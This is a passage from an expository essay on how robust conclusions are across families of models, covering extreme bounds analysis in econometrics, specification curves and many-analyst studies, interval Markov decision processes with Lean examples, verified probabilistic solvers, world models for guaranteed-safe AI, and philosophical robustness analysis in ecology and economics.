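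| Group | Variables it considers important | Murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 to −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chance of execution | −28.66 to 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 to 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 to 4.10 |

Right wingers and rational maximizers can conclude that executions deter murder however they combine the variables they consider doubtful, but the other three groups can't. Leamer decided that any conclusion about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe. He added that he had ignored the possibility that states impose the death penalty because they have many murders.

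But the table overstates the disagreement. Bleeding hearts and believers in crimes of passion count punishment itself as doubtful, so the restrictions they allow include setting the effect of executions to zero, and their bounds had to include zero whatever the data showed. Only the eye-for-an-eye group considers the chance of execution important and still gets bounds on both sides of zero.

### What wide bounds mean

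McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What will take the con out of econometrics?*, objected that extreme bounds come from highly arbitrary restrictions. In the towns example, the negative estimate requires an index that counts road repairs twice as heavily as mild weather, which nobody would propose as a control. The researcher also chooses which variables to treat as free and which as doubtful, and one who wants a particular answer can search for the sorting that gives it. In the discussion-paper version, they compare this search to the selective reporting that Leamer wanted to end.

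They also showed that the bounds contain no information beyond what standard tests already provide. Let β̂ be the estimate with all *q* doubtful variables in the regression and β̃ the estimate with none of them. Let σ̂² and σ̃² be the variances of the errors in the two regressions, and se the standard error. In a version that Ericsson credits to Trevor Breusch, the bounds are

$$\frac{\hat\beta+\tilde\beta}{2}\;\pm\;\frac12\sqrt{\left(\mathrm{se}(\hat\beta)^2-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\tilde\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{se}(\tilde\beta)^2\right)qF}$$

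Here *F* is the usual statistic for testing whether all the doubtful variables can be dropped together. The term in large brackets measures how much the doubtful variables overlap with the focus variable. The bounds are therefore wide when the doubtful variables both overlap with the focus variable and greatly improve the fit. But the researcher has good reason to keep a variable that greatly improves the fit, so wide bounds may show only that leaving out an important variable gives bad estimates.

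Ericsson illustrates this with data generated by *y* = *x* − 3*z* plus random noise, where *x* and *z* have a correlation of 0.5. The regression with *z* correctly estimates the effect of *x* as 1, while the regression without it gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. The bounds include zero, so the effect counts as fragile under this method, even though with 100 observations the correct estimate is typically more than eight standard errors from zero. Narrow bounds can also mislead, because regressions that all omit the same hidden cause may give similar but wrong estimates.

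McAleer, Pagan and Volker recommended starting with a general model, simplifying it and testing the result rigorously. Leamer replied in 1985 that this was just one ad hoc way of searching the possible models, setting coefficients to zero whenever they failed a test at an arbitrary significance level. He wanted a set of assumptions wide enough to be credible that still led to a range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. His objection has some force for the murder data, because with 44 states and more than a dozen variables, a test can easily miss a control that matters.

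In *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, Ehrlich and Liu (1999) applied extreme bounds to well-known economic models of demand, production and investment in education, and argued that the results exposed flaws in the method. If the method would also reject the law of demand, its result for deterrence is weak evidence. They then used economic theory to choose the controls and found support for deterrence.

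Isaac Ehrlich had a stake in this, because his well-known 1975 study claimed to show that executions deter murder. The theory he and Liu relied on treats crime as a response to incentives, which Leamer's bleeding hearts would dispute. Leamer's table supports the conclusion that anyone who accepts such a theory should find deterrence, since the rational maximizer has the narrowest bounds. The dispute is over whether to accept the theory, which these regressions can't settle. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the research so far did not show whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect.

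### Keeping only models that fit

A natural fix is to ignore regressions that fit the data badly. Leamer and Leonard suggested keeping only coefficients that the data do not reject at, say, the 95% level. *Reasonable Extreme Bounds Analysis* (Granger and Uhlig, 1988) similarly uses *R*², the share of the outcome's variation that a regression explains. It excludes any regression whose *R*² falls too far below that of the regression with all the variables.

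Suppose the regression with both controls explains 93.1% of the variation in injuries prevented. The index 2*z*₁ + *z*₂, which gave the estimate of −0.5, explains only 80.6%, so most cut-offs would exclude it. But the index *z*₁ + *z*₂, which counts repairs and weather equally, explains 91.9% and gives an estimate of exactly zero. Every remaining estimate is positive with a cut-off of 92%, but some are negative with a cut-off of 91%.

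The conclusion therefore no longer holds once the analyst admits regressions that explain about 1.2 percentage points less of the variance than the best one. Whether that is a small loss depends on the amount of data. With 200 towns, a standard test would firmly reject equal weights, but with 20 towns it wouldn't. Leamer and Leonard's version, unlike a fixed cut-off for *R*², takes the amount of data into account.

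### Four million regressions

The biggest dispute over these methods arose in research on why some countries grow faster than others. Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions*, tested variables that earlier studies had linked to growth. Every regression included a country's initial income, investment, secondary-school enrolment and population growth, plus the variable under test and up to three others from a pool. They tried subsets of the pool, not arbitrary indexes, and widened the bounds by two standard errors at each end. A variable passed only if its effect was statistically significant, with the same sign, at both bounds.

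According to Minier's *Nonlinearities and Robustness in Growth Regressions* (2007), only initial income, investment and schooling passed the test, while more than 30 other variables failed. Some economists concluded that they could learn nothing about growth from such regressions.

Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, blamed the test. If a researcher runs enough regressions, one of them is almost bound to give the wrong sign. He tested 59 variables, combining each with three fixed ones and every possible trio of the other 58. The number of regressions for each variable was

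$$\frac{58\times57\times56}{3\times2\times1} = 30{,}856$$

Of the 59 variables, only the Confucian share of the population passed the extreme bounds test. That share is zero in most countries and mainly picks out the fast-growing economies of East Asia. But some of the variables that failed were significant in 99% of their regressions, and others in fewer than 1%.

Sala-i-Martin therefore replaced the extremes with an average over all the regressions. For regression *j*, let Φⱼ be the share of the estimate's distribution that lies above zero, and let *Lⱼ* be its likelihood, a measure of how well it fits. The average is

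$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_j L_j\,\Phi_j}{\sum_j L_j}$$

If Φ is 0.95, 95% of the weighted distribution lies above zero, or below zero for a variable that reduces growth. Of the 59 variables, 21 scored above 0.95, including the rule of law, which went with faster growth, and wars and revolutions, which went with slower growth.

This is a different kind of claim from Levine and Renelt's. A variable that passes their test has the same sign in every regression in the set, so the conclusion holds if any one of those regressions is right. A score of 0.95 allows some regressions to disagree, and it can be read as the probability that the effect is positive only if each regression's weight is the probability that the regression is correct. Sala-i-Martin acknowledged that the weights might not be these probabilities. For example, a regression that includes investment may fit well because growth encourages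 investment, rather than the reverse. He therefore also reported unweighted averages, but these depend on which variables are in the pool, since adding five measures of political stability would make regressions that include political stability more common.

Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, developed the averaging further with Bayesian methods. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, instead gave a program a regression with all the variables and let it remove the unnecessary ones. They finished less than 15 minutes after receiving the data. Ericsson favours this approach because averaging gives weight to regressions that the data reject. But readers can't tell from a single final model how close the alternatives came.

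### What the growth regressions left fixed

All these searches varied the controls but kept other assumptions fixed, such as that each variable's effect follows a straight line. Minier repeated Levine and Renelt's test with their own data and allowed for curves. Government spending, income taxes and trade, which had failed before, now passed. When she let a variable's effect depend on how rich the country was at the start, four measures of taxes and spending passed. The finding that almost nothing is robust therefore depended partly on assuming straight lines.

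Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, varied the set of countries instead. They used a method that fits the bulk of the data and then flags countries far from the general pattern. It flagged between 1 and 15 countries, depending on the variable. When these were removed, several variables became significant, including inflation and changes in the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, and none lost significance.

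Including the same controls in every regression can also change the question being answered. Suppose low taxes raise growth only by encouraging investment. Levine and Renelt always controlled for investment, so their regressions compared countries with equal investment and would not show the benefit of low taxes. Sala-i-Martin ran his whole set of regressions both with and without investment for this reason. A researcher should leave investment out to estimate the total effect of taxes, and include it to estimate whether taxes affect growth in other ways. If a set contains both kinds of regression, the estimates may vary widely simply because they answer different questions.

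### Specification curves and multiverses

Later methods vary more than the choice of controls. In a *multiverse analysis*, which Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel proposed in 2016, researchers list the defensible options at every step, including data cleaning, and run every combination. The analyst comparing towns might consider two definitions of an injury, three ways of handling unusual towns, four sets of controls and two forms of the regression formula, which makes 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses.

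Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a closely related method, the *specification curve*. It arranges the estimates from lowest to highest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. Unlike an overall range, the curve lets readers see, for example, that all the negative estimates use injuries recorded by the police, and they can then ask whether police records are reliable.

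The 48 estimates come from the same data and so aren't independent, which is why Simonsohn and his colleagues test the curve as a whole. If a lottery had decided how far each town cut its limit, the analyst could remove any real effect by shuffling the cuts among the towns at random, then run all 48 analyses again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance produces a median estimate as large as the original. Without a lottery, the analyst has to simulate "no effect" another way, and all 48 analyses may still omit the same hidden cause.

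These methods avoid strange indexes of repairs and weather because someone has to defend each option. But the share of estimates that agree still depends on which options are listed. If 16 of the 48 estimates are negative, all because of one way of handling unusual towns, then a third of the analyses disagree with the rest. Adding three more ways of handling them that all give positive estimates reduces that share to a sixth without any new evidence about the towns. Reporting which choice reverses the conclusion is more informative, because people can then argue about that choice.

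### Many analysts, one dataset

A researcher working alone may leave out specifications that others would consider obvious. In *many-analyst* studies, independent teams use the same data to answer the same question. Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and their colleagues published an early example in 2018, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect.

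Nate Breznau and his colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. In 2022 they reported that the teams' answers ranged from clearly negative effects to clearly positive ones, and that the analytical choices they could identify explained less than 5% of the variation. Leamer had imagined groups whose prior opinions shaped their specifications, and George Borjas and Breznau later found such groups among the teams. Those that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for social programmes, and those that opposed it tended to find more negative ones.

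In 2025, Balazs Aczel, Barnabas Szaszi and their colleagues released a much larger test, in which at least five analysts re-examined one claim from each of 100 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Only 34% of the new analyses closely matched the original effect, rising to 57% when the permitted difference was four times as wide. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite. Claims about the direction of an effect were therefore much more robust than claims about its size, as expected, since they are weaker.

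Some economists would rather make the choice of controls matter less. According to The Incidental Economist, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argue that Leamer's diagnosis was right but that his remedy was not necessarily the right one. They favour better research designs, such as experiments and policy changes that resemble them. In the towns example, the estimates vary only because towns that cut their limits more also repaired their roads more. If a lottery had set the limits, repairs would be unrelated to the cuts except by chance, and every regression would give an estimate close to 0.5. Leamer accepted that randomization lets researchers ignore most other variables at little risk, though he denied that any experiment is entirely free of bias.

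## Proving a result for a whole family of models

Even if all 48 analyses of the speed-limit data gave the same result, a 49th based on different choices could give a different one. A proof can cover every model in a family at once, including models that nobody has considered separately. Engineers use such proofs for machines, networks and control systems whose failure probabilities they know only roughly.

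### Testing some models and proving a theorem about all of them

Suppose a toy that works at the start of any year breaks during that year with probability *p*, which is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 (the numbers are invented). The maker replaces toys that break in the first year, so the owner hopes that the chance of the toy surviving the first year and breaking in the second, (1 − *p*)*p*, is at most 20%. At *p* = 0.5 the chance is 25%, even though it is only 16% at both ends of the range.

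Write *M* ⊨ *φ* for "the property *φ* holds in the model *M*", and 𝓜 for the family of models. Testing *n* models establishes *n* separate statements:

$$M_1\models\varphi,\quad M_2\models\varphi,\quad\dots,\quad M_n\models\varphi$$

A robustness theorem is a single statement about all of them:

$$\forall M\in\mathcal M:\; M\models\varphi$$

The tests imply the theorem only if they cover every model in the family, or if someone proves that no untested model does worse than the tested ones.

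Now take a machine that fails at each step with the same probability *p*, between 0.001 and 0.002. It survives 100 steps with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. In Lean, without their proofs, a test of one machine and a theorem about every machine look like this:

```lean
theorem one_model : 1 - (1 - 0.0015 : ℝ)^100 ≤ 0.182

theorem every_model (p : ℝ) (low : 0.001 ≤ p) (high : p ≤ 0.002) :
    1 - (1 - p)^100 ≤ 0.182
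```

A calculation proves the first. In the second, `p` stands for any number in the range, so the theorem covers infinitely many machines and needs an argument. The larger *p* is, the smaller (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ becomes, so the worst case is *p* = 0.002 and the best is *p* = 0.001. The chance of failure within 100 steps therefore lies between

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.998^{100}\approx 18.1\%$$

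The proof of `every_model` never uses the premise `low`, so a linter for unused hypotheses would flag it. Only the lower figure of 9.5% depends on that premise.

### The worst probabilities at each step

A *Markov chain* describes a system that moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds actions that somebody can choose in each state. Both require exact probabilities, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often don't have them. An *interval* Markov chain or MDP instead gives a range for each probability, and so describes a whole family of models.

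Let *Fₙ*(*s*) be the worst-case chance of failing within *n* steps, starting from state *s*, if the operator chooses actions as cautiously as possible. It is always 1 in the failed state, and *F*₀ is 0 everywhere else. For the other states,

$$F_n(s)=\min_{a}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,F_{n-1}(s')$$

This is a *robust Bellman equation*. The sum is the average chance of failure after one more step. The maximum takes the worst probabilities *P* that the ranges allow for state *s* and action *a*, and the minimum then takes the best action. For rewards, Suilen and colleagues give the same equation with the maximum and minimum swapped.

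The machine has only one working state and no actions, so the equation becomes

$$F_n=\max_{0.001\le p\le 0.002}\bigl[\,p+(1-p)F_{n-1}\,\bigr]$$

Failing now is worse than having a chance to fail later, so the maximum is always at *p* = 0.002. Each step then multiplies the chance of survival by 0.998, so the equation again gives an 18.1% chance of failure within 100 steps.

The worst probabilities take slightly more work to find when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a pump that is fine today will be fine, leaking or broken tomorrow.

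| Condition tomorrow | Range of probabilities | Chance of breaking by the end of the week | Worst probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.01 to 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Leaking | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Fine | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The upper ends add up to 1.3, so the three probabilities can't all be at their highest. To find the highest chance of breaking, we start each probability at its lower end, which uses 0.56 and leaves 0.44. We distribute this from the worst outcome to the best, giving each as much as its range allows. "Broken" takes 0.09, "leaking" takes 0.25, and "fine" takes the remaining 0.10. The chance of breaking is then 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 19%. Distributing the 0.44 in the opposite order gives the lowest chance, 7.3%.

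If the operator can run the pump at half speed instead, and that puts the chance between 12% and 15%, the equation selects half speed because its worst case is better than full speed's. Full speed might still turn out better.

*Robust value iteration* repeats this calculation for every state until the answers stop changing. Two widely used programs, PRISM and Storm, implement it, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026). The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) includes interval MDPs. In 2024, Suilen and colleagues described general-purpose tools for such families as relatively limited.

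Engineers also use ranges to simplify a model that they know in detail. Suppose a boiler's chance of overheating in the next minute rises smoothly from 0.01 at 80 °C to 0.02 at 85 °C. Engineers can treat all those temperatures as one state with the range 0.01 to 0.02, which is true, whereas giving that state a single probability would be a false idealization. Anything proved about the interval model also holds for the detailed one. Here they can prove that the detailed model belongs to the family instead of assuming it.

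### A fixed unknown and a changing one

An interval can mean two things. The probability may be one fixed number that nobody knows, or it may take a new value within the range at every visit to the state. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (2018) defines both readings. In Lean, the second replaces the number `p` with a sequence:

```lean
theorem every_sequence (p : ℕ → ℝ) (high : ∀ i, p i ≤ 0.002) :
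    1 - ∏ i ∈ Finset.range 100, (1 - p i) ≤ 0.182
```

Every constant sequence is a sequence, so this theorem implies `every_model`. For the machine, the weaker premise gives the same answers, 9.5% and 18.1%. A higher probability of failure at any step makes failure within 100 steps more likely, so the worst sequence is 0.002 at every step. The weaker premise also doesn't require failures at different steps to be independent. The bound holds even if each step's probability depends on everything that has happened so far, provided it never exceeds 0.002.

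For the toy, the two readings give different answers. If *p* is fixed, the chance of breaking in the second year is (1 − *p*)*p*, which lies between 16% and 25%. If *p* can change from year to year, the chance is (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. This is highest, at 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a toy that is sturdy in the first year and fragile in the second, and lowest, at 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for the reverse. An owner who would accept anything up to 30% should be satisfied if *p* is fixed, but not if it can change.

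The difference arises because the question is about a specific year. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that both readings give the same answer for interval chains when the question is only whether a system will *ever* reach some state. In that case, the possible futures from a state are the same on every visit, so the worst probabilities on the first visit are still the worst on the next.

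Several states or actions may also share one unknown. The robust Bellman equation chooses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, which is exact only if those choices are independent, a property called *rectangularity*. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, each worth either 50 or 100. An unknown *x*, between 0.1 and 0.9, is the probability of getting 50 after the first action and of getting 100 after the second. If the worst *x* is chosen separately for each action, the agent can guarantee an average of only 55. But if *x* must be the same for both actions, the agent can guarantee an average of 75 by tossing a coin to choose between them, because the averages for the two actions always add up to 150.

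Ignoring the link between the two actions is therefore safe but pessimistic, while keeping it makes the problem harder. Another introduction, also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows that rectangular families are the only ones for which a robust Bellman equation works for all rewards, starting points and discount rates. Suilen and colleagues report that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard.

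### Finding where a property holds

*Parametric model checking* starts from the property and looks for the values that support it. The user writes probabilities as formulas in unknowns such as *p*, and the program returns the region of values in which the property holds. For the machine, the chance of failure within 100 steps is at most 10% exactly when *p* is at most about 0.00105. For the toy, solving (1 − *p*)*p* ≤ 0.2 gives two separate regions:

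$$p\le 0.276 \quad\text{or}\quad p\ge 0.724$$

These are weakest sufficient conditions, like the ones that quantifier elimination computes, and the exact method described in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) gives the equations to an SMT solver. For larger models, *parameter lifting* is faster but approximate:

1. Take a region, such as all *p* from 0.2 to 0.8.
2. Pretend that each state has its own copy of *p*, and compute the best and worst cases.
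3. If the worst case has the property, mark the region safe. If even the best case lacks it, mark the region unsafe. Otherwise split the region and try again.

For the toy model, the first attempt gives a range of 4% to 64%, which is inconclusive. Splitting the range of *p* into smaller regions gives tighter bounds. If *p* is between 0.2 and 0.24, the chance is at most 0.8 × 0.24 = 19.2%, so that region is safe. If *p* is between 0.45 and 0.55, the chance is at least 0.45 × 0.45, or just over 20%, so that region is unsafe. Splitting reduces the error from using separate copies of *p*, as it does in interval arithmetic when a variable appears twice. However finely the method splits the range, small regions around 0.276 and 0.724 will stay undecided.

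*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced parameter lifting and reports that the method could quickly classify at least 95% of the parameter space for models with millions of states and thousands of transitions that depend on parameters. The number of different parameters matters more than the number of these transitions. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) recommends the method for up to about 15 parameters, or for more if it makes little difference that parts of the model share parameters. Halving each of 15 parameter ranges once produces 32,768 regions. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) extends the method with finer approximations.

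When somebody also has to choose a policy π, the order of the quantifiers changes what the theorem promises:

$$\exists\pi\;\forall p:\ \varphi \qquad\text{or}\qquad \forall p\;\exists\pi:\ \varphi$$

Suilen and colleagues use the example of a drone flying in uncertain weather. The first statement means that one flight plan is safe in every kind of weather. The second means that for each kind of weather there is a safe plan, which helps only a pilot who knows the weather before choosing a plan.

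### Machine-checked solvers

A theorem about a large model depends on the program that did the arithmetic, and the most common method, standard value iteration, can give a badly wrong answer because it stops when two successive estimates are nearly equal. Suppose a machine fails at each step with probability 0.0000005, and the program stops once its estimate of the probability of eventual failure changes by less than 0.000001. The estimate starts at 0 and moves to 0.0000005, and the program stops there, although the machine is certain to fail eventually and the correct probability is 1.

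*Interval iteration* avoids this error by also working down from an upper bound of 1. The gap between the two bounds shows how far off the answer could be. In this example, the upper bound stays at 1 and the lower bound needs about 28 million steps to get within 0.000001 of it. The "interval" is a range around the answer, while the model's own probabilities are exact.

In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) used Isabelle/HOL to verify a program that computes lower and upper bounds on a probability for each state of a Markov decision process (MDP). They proved that, for every state of any well-formed MDP, the true probability lies between the two bounds. The proof covers the low-level code and its rounding. They also proved that the bounds meet if the arithmetic is exact. They did not prove this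 for rounded arithmetic, but the bounds came within 0.000001 of each other in every test.

The program solved each of 49 test problems, which had between one million and 100 million states, in under ten minutes, at about the same speed as unverified programs. The earlier methods in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) were too slow to compete because they used exact arithmetic. But the timings cover only the iteration, and unverified code still builds and simplifies the model beforehand.

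Another approach is to have an unverified program find the answer and a verified one check it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) does this with *certificates*. A certificate for upper bounds lists a proposed bound for each state. If applying the Bellman equation once raises none of them, they are all correct.

With a 15-minute limit on each run, the two best methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. The verified checker needed a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually under 30 seconds for up to about a million. Producing a certificate usually took too long for models with more than ten million states. The checks also exposed bugs in the code that Chatterjee and colleagues were adding to Storm. Nobody has verified the steps that read the files and build the model.

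Both projects deal with one model at a time, but the reasoning behind certificates extends to families. Suppose a job finishes each day with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.002, and otherwise continues. Somebody claims that the chance of its ever failing is at most 2%. Failure is likeliest when the first probability is 0.1 and the second is 0.002, so the only calculation needed is

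$$0.002\times 1+0.1\times 0+0.898\times 0.02=0.01996\le 0.02$$

The proposed value doesn't rise in the worst case, so it doesn't rise for any other probabilities in the ranges. One line of arithmetic therefore proves the bound for the whole family, even if the probabilities change every day.

### Sets of world models for AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such a proof should have three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* says what must not happen, and a *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model may be a single model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. With a set 𝓜, a guarantee could take the form

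$$\forall M\in\mathcal M:\; P_M(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon$$

where *ε* is the largest acceptable probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. They don't require a complete model of the world, because the detail needed depends on the specification and on how people will use the system.

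Building such models is the hard part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on this approach called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would combine scientific world models with proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that AI has progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where a program's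 behaviour is easier to describe exactly than the physical world.

The plan still uses a family of models. Ammann wants a modelling language for both *Bayesian* uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and *Knightian* uncertainty, which only lists them. According to ARIA's *funded projects* page, the theory teams should find ways to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system, so that the model allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. The boiler's range of 0.01 to 0.02 is a small example. As of May 2026, the programme still aimed to deliver a definition of the language, so the approach has not yet been shown to handle the complicated settings it was meant for.

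### What a larger family costs

A wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but it supports a weaker conclusion. For the machine:

| Range for *p* | Chance of failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.0014 to 0.0016 | 13.1% to 14.8% |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 9.5% to 18.1% |
| 0.0005 to 0.004 | 4.9% to 33.0% |
| 0 to 0.01 | 0% to 63.4% |

Including zero in the range can make the conclusion useless. Suppose a machine runs forever with a fixed probability of failing at each step. It will certainly fail eventually if that probability is positive, however small, but never if it is zero. If the range starts at zero, the chance of eventual failure could therefore be either 0 or 1. Data can't settle which, because no amount of trouble-free running distinguishes zero from a tiny positive number. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. Samples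 alone can't certify that a system will reach a goal with probability 1, but they can if people already know a minimum for the nonzero probabilities.

The computation can also become too hard, even for a finite list of models. Suppose a robot is in one of several known buildings but can't tell which. Checking a given plan against each building is straightforward. Finding one plan that works in all of them is much harder, because everything the robot has seen so far is evidence about which building it's in, and the best next move may depend on all of it. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with probability 1 is feasible for two models, but PSPACE-complete when the number of models has no fixed limit. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder.

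Finally, the proof does not show that the real system belongs to the family. `every_model` does not cover a machine whose real failure probability is 0.003, which has a 26% chance of failing within 100 steps. Justifying a range can take a lot of data. Suppose engineers have estimated *p* as 0.0015 and want to be 95% sure that they are within 0.0005 of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality, which Suilen and colleagues mention for this purpose, requires about 7.4 million observed steps. A calculation that accounts for how rare failures are requires only about 23,000. But in a model with 1,000 such ranges, each range needs 99.995% confidence so that the error probabilities, added together, still leave 95% confidence in all of them.

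Ammann's plan includes checking, while a system runs, whether observations still fit the mathematical model. Such checks can show that a family is wrong. If 40 out of 100 machines fail within 100 steps, and they fail independently, a range of failure probabilities per step that ends at 0.002 is almost certainly too narrow. If 15 fail, the data fit the range, but they also fit machines that wear out, whose failure probability rises from below 0.001 to above 0.002.

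## When every model in the family contains known falsehoods

An engineer can hope that a machine's real failure probability lies in the range that a theorem covers. Economists, biologists and climate scientists often know that every model they have misdescribes the system they study, because it contains idealizations such as infinitely many buyers or a population with a fractional number of animals. If ten such models agree, there are ten unsound arguments for the same conclusion, and philosophers disagree about whether the agreement is evidence for anything.

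### Foxes, rabbits and poison

A famous result in ecology, the *Volterra principle*, comes from a model with two equations. Let *N* be the number of rabbits and *Q* the number of foxes:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN-aNQ,\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=abNQ-mQ$$

Here *r* is the rabbits' growth rate without foxes, *a* is how efficiently foxes catch rabbits, *b* is the number of new foxes that each caught rabbit supports, and *m* is the foxes' death rate. Both populations stay constant when *N* = *m*/(*ab*) and *Q* = *r*/*a*. Now suppose a poison kills rabbits and foxes at the same rate *d*. This lowers *r* to *r* − *d* and raises *m* to *m* + *d*, so the constant levels become

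$$N=\frac{m+d}{ab},\qquad Q=\frac{r-d}{a}$$

With *r* = 0.5, *m* = 0.3, *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.1, the rabbits increase from 300 to 400 and the foxes fall from 50 to 40. A poison that harms both species therefore shifts the balance towards the prey, which matters to a farmer who sprays insects that other insects eat.

No real population follows these equations. They assume that foxes never get full, rabbits never run out of grass, and population sizes need not be whole numbers. But ecologists have derived the principle from many other models, each with its own false assumptions.

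### The case for robustness analysis

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, he wrote in a passage that Schupbach quotes, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this method *robustness analysis*.

Let *C* be the assumptions that the models share, *V*₁ to *Vₙ* the simplifications that differ between them, and *R* the result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, write the evidence as a series of proofs:

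$$C,V_1\vdash R,\quad C,V_2\vdash R,\quad\dots,\quad C,V_n\vdash R$$

By logic alone, these proofs can be combined into one with a weaker premise:

$$C,\;(V_1\lor V_2\lor\dots\lor V_n)\vdash R$$

The new premise requires only that at least one of the simplifications is true. But if all of them are false, so is the new premise, and the argument is still unsound. To get any further, defenders of robustness analysis need an inductive argument:

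1. *R* follows from *C* together with each of *V*₁ to *Vₙ*.
2. These simplifications distort reality in different ways.
3. So *R* probably depends on *C* and not on the distortions.
4. *C* is at least roughly true of the real system.
5. So *R* is probably true of the real system, other things being equal.

A proof assistant could check step 1. Steps 2 and 4 need evidence from elsewhere, and steps 3 and 5 could be wrong even if everything before them is right. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, who gave a detailed account of the method in 2006, also reasoned in the opposite direction. As Panjwani and Lehtinen quote him, if a varied enough set of models shares a structure, then observing *R* in a real system makes it likely that the structure is present and producing *R*. That inference is riskier because another mechanism might produce *R*.

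Kuorikoski and colleagues illustrate the method with Paul Krugman's 1991 model of where industry locates. In this model, firms and workers crowd into one of two regions if production is much cheaper on a large scale, firms have strong market power and manufactured goods are cheap to ship. Some of the model's assumptions describe the mechanism, such as that goods cost something to ship. Others leave out a further influence, such as the cost of shipping food. The rest, which Kuorikoski and colleagues call *tractability assumptions*, only make the mathematics manageable. For example, Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of every shipment melts away like an iceberg, so he didn't have to model a transport industry.

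In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and his co-authors replaced the melting shipments with costs that rise in a straight line, and also changed the formula for consumers' preferences. Firms still crowded together under the same conditions. But when Ottaviano and Jacques-François Thisse made food costly to ship, industry could stay spread out even if manufactured goods were cheap to ship. This failure revealed a cause that the original model had left out, the cost of shipping food. *Robustness analysis*, a 2023 survey by Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, also stresses the value of finding that a result is not robust.

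### Models that share an error

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models may reflect only what the models have in common. If we know one of the models is true, a result they all imply must be true. If all of them are false, or if we don't know whether any is true, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. They also asked what it could mean for such models to be independent. The models can't be logically independent if they share assumptions, and it makes little sense to treat them as random draws from a population of models.

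Many models of evolution agreed that selection between groups has no effect. Kuorikoski and colleagues cite William Wimsatt's argument that the models agreed only because they shared a hidden simplification. As with the 48 analyses of the speed-limit data, checking more models with the same simplification would not have exposed it.

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that a model isn't simply true or false as a whole. Economists may have good evidence that goods are costly to ship and none that shipments melt. If they can derive the result without assuming that shipments melt, they have one less reason to doubt it. On this view, the errors that tractability assumptions introduce have to be independent, rather than the models themselves. Modellers should have no reason to think that if one assumption misleads them in a certain way, the other does too.

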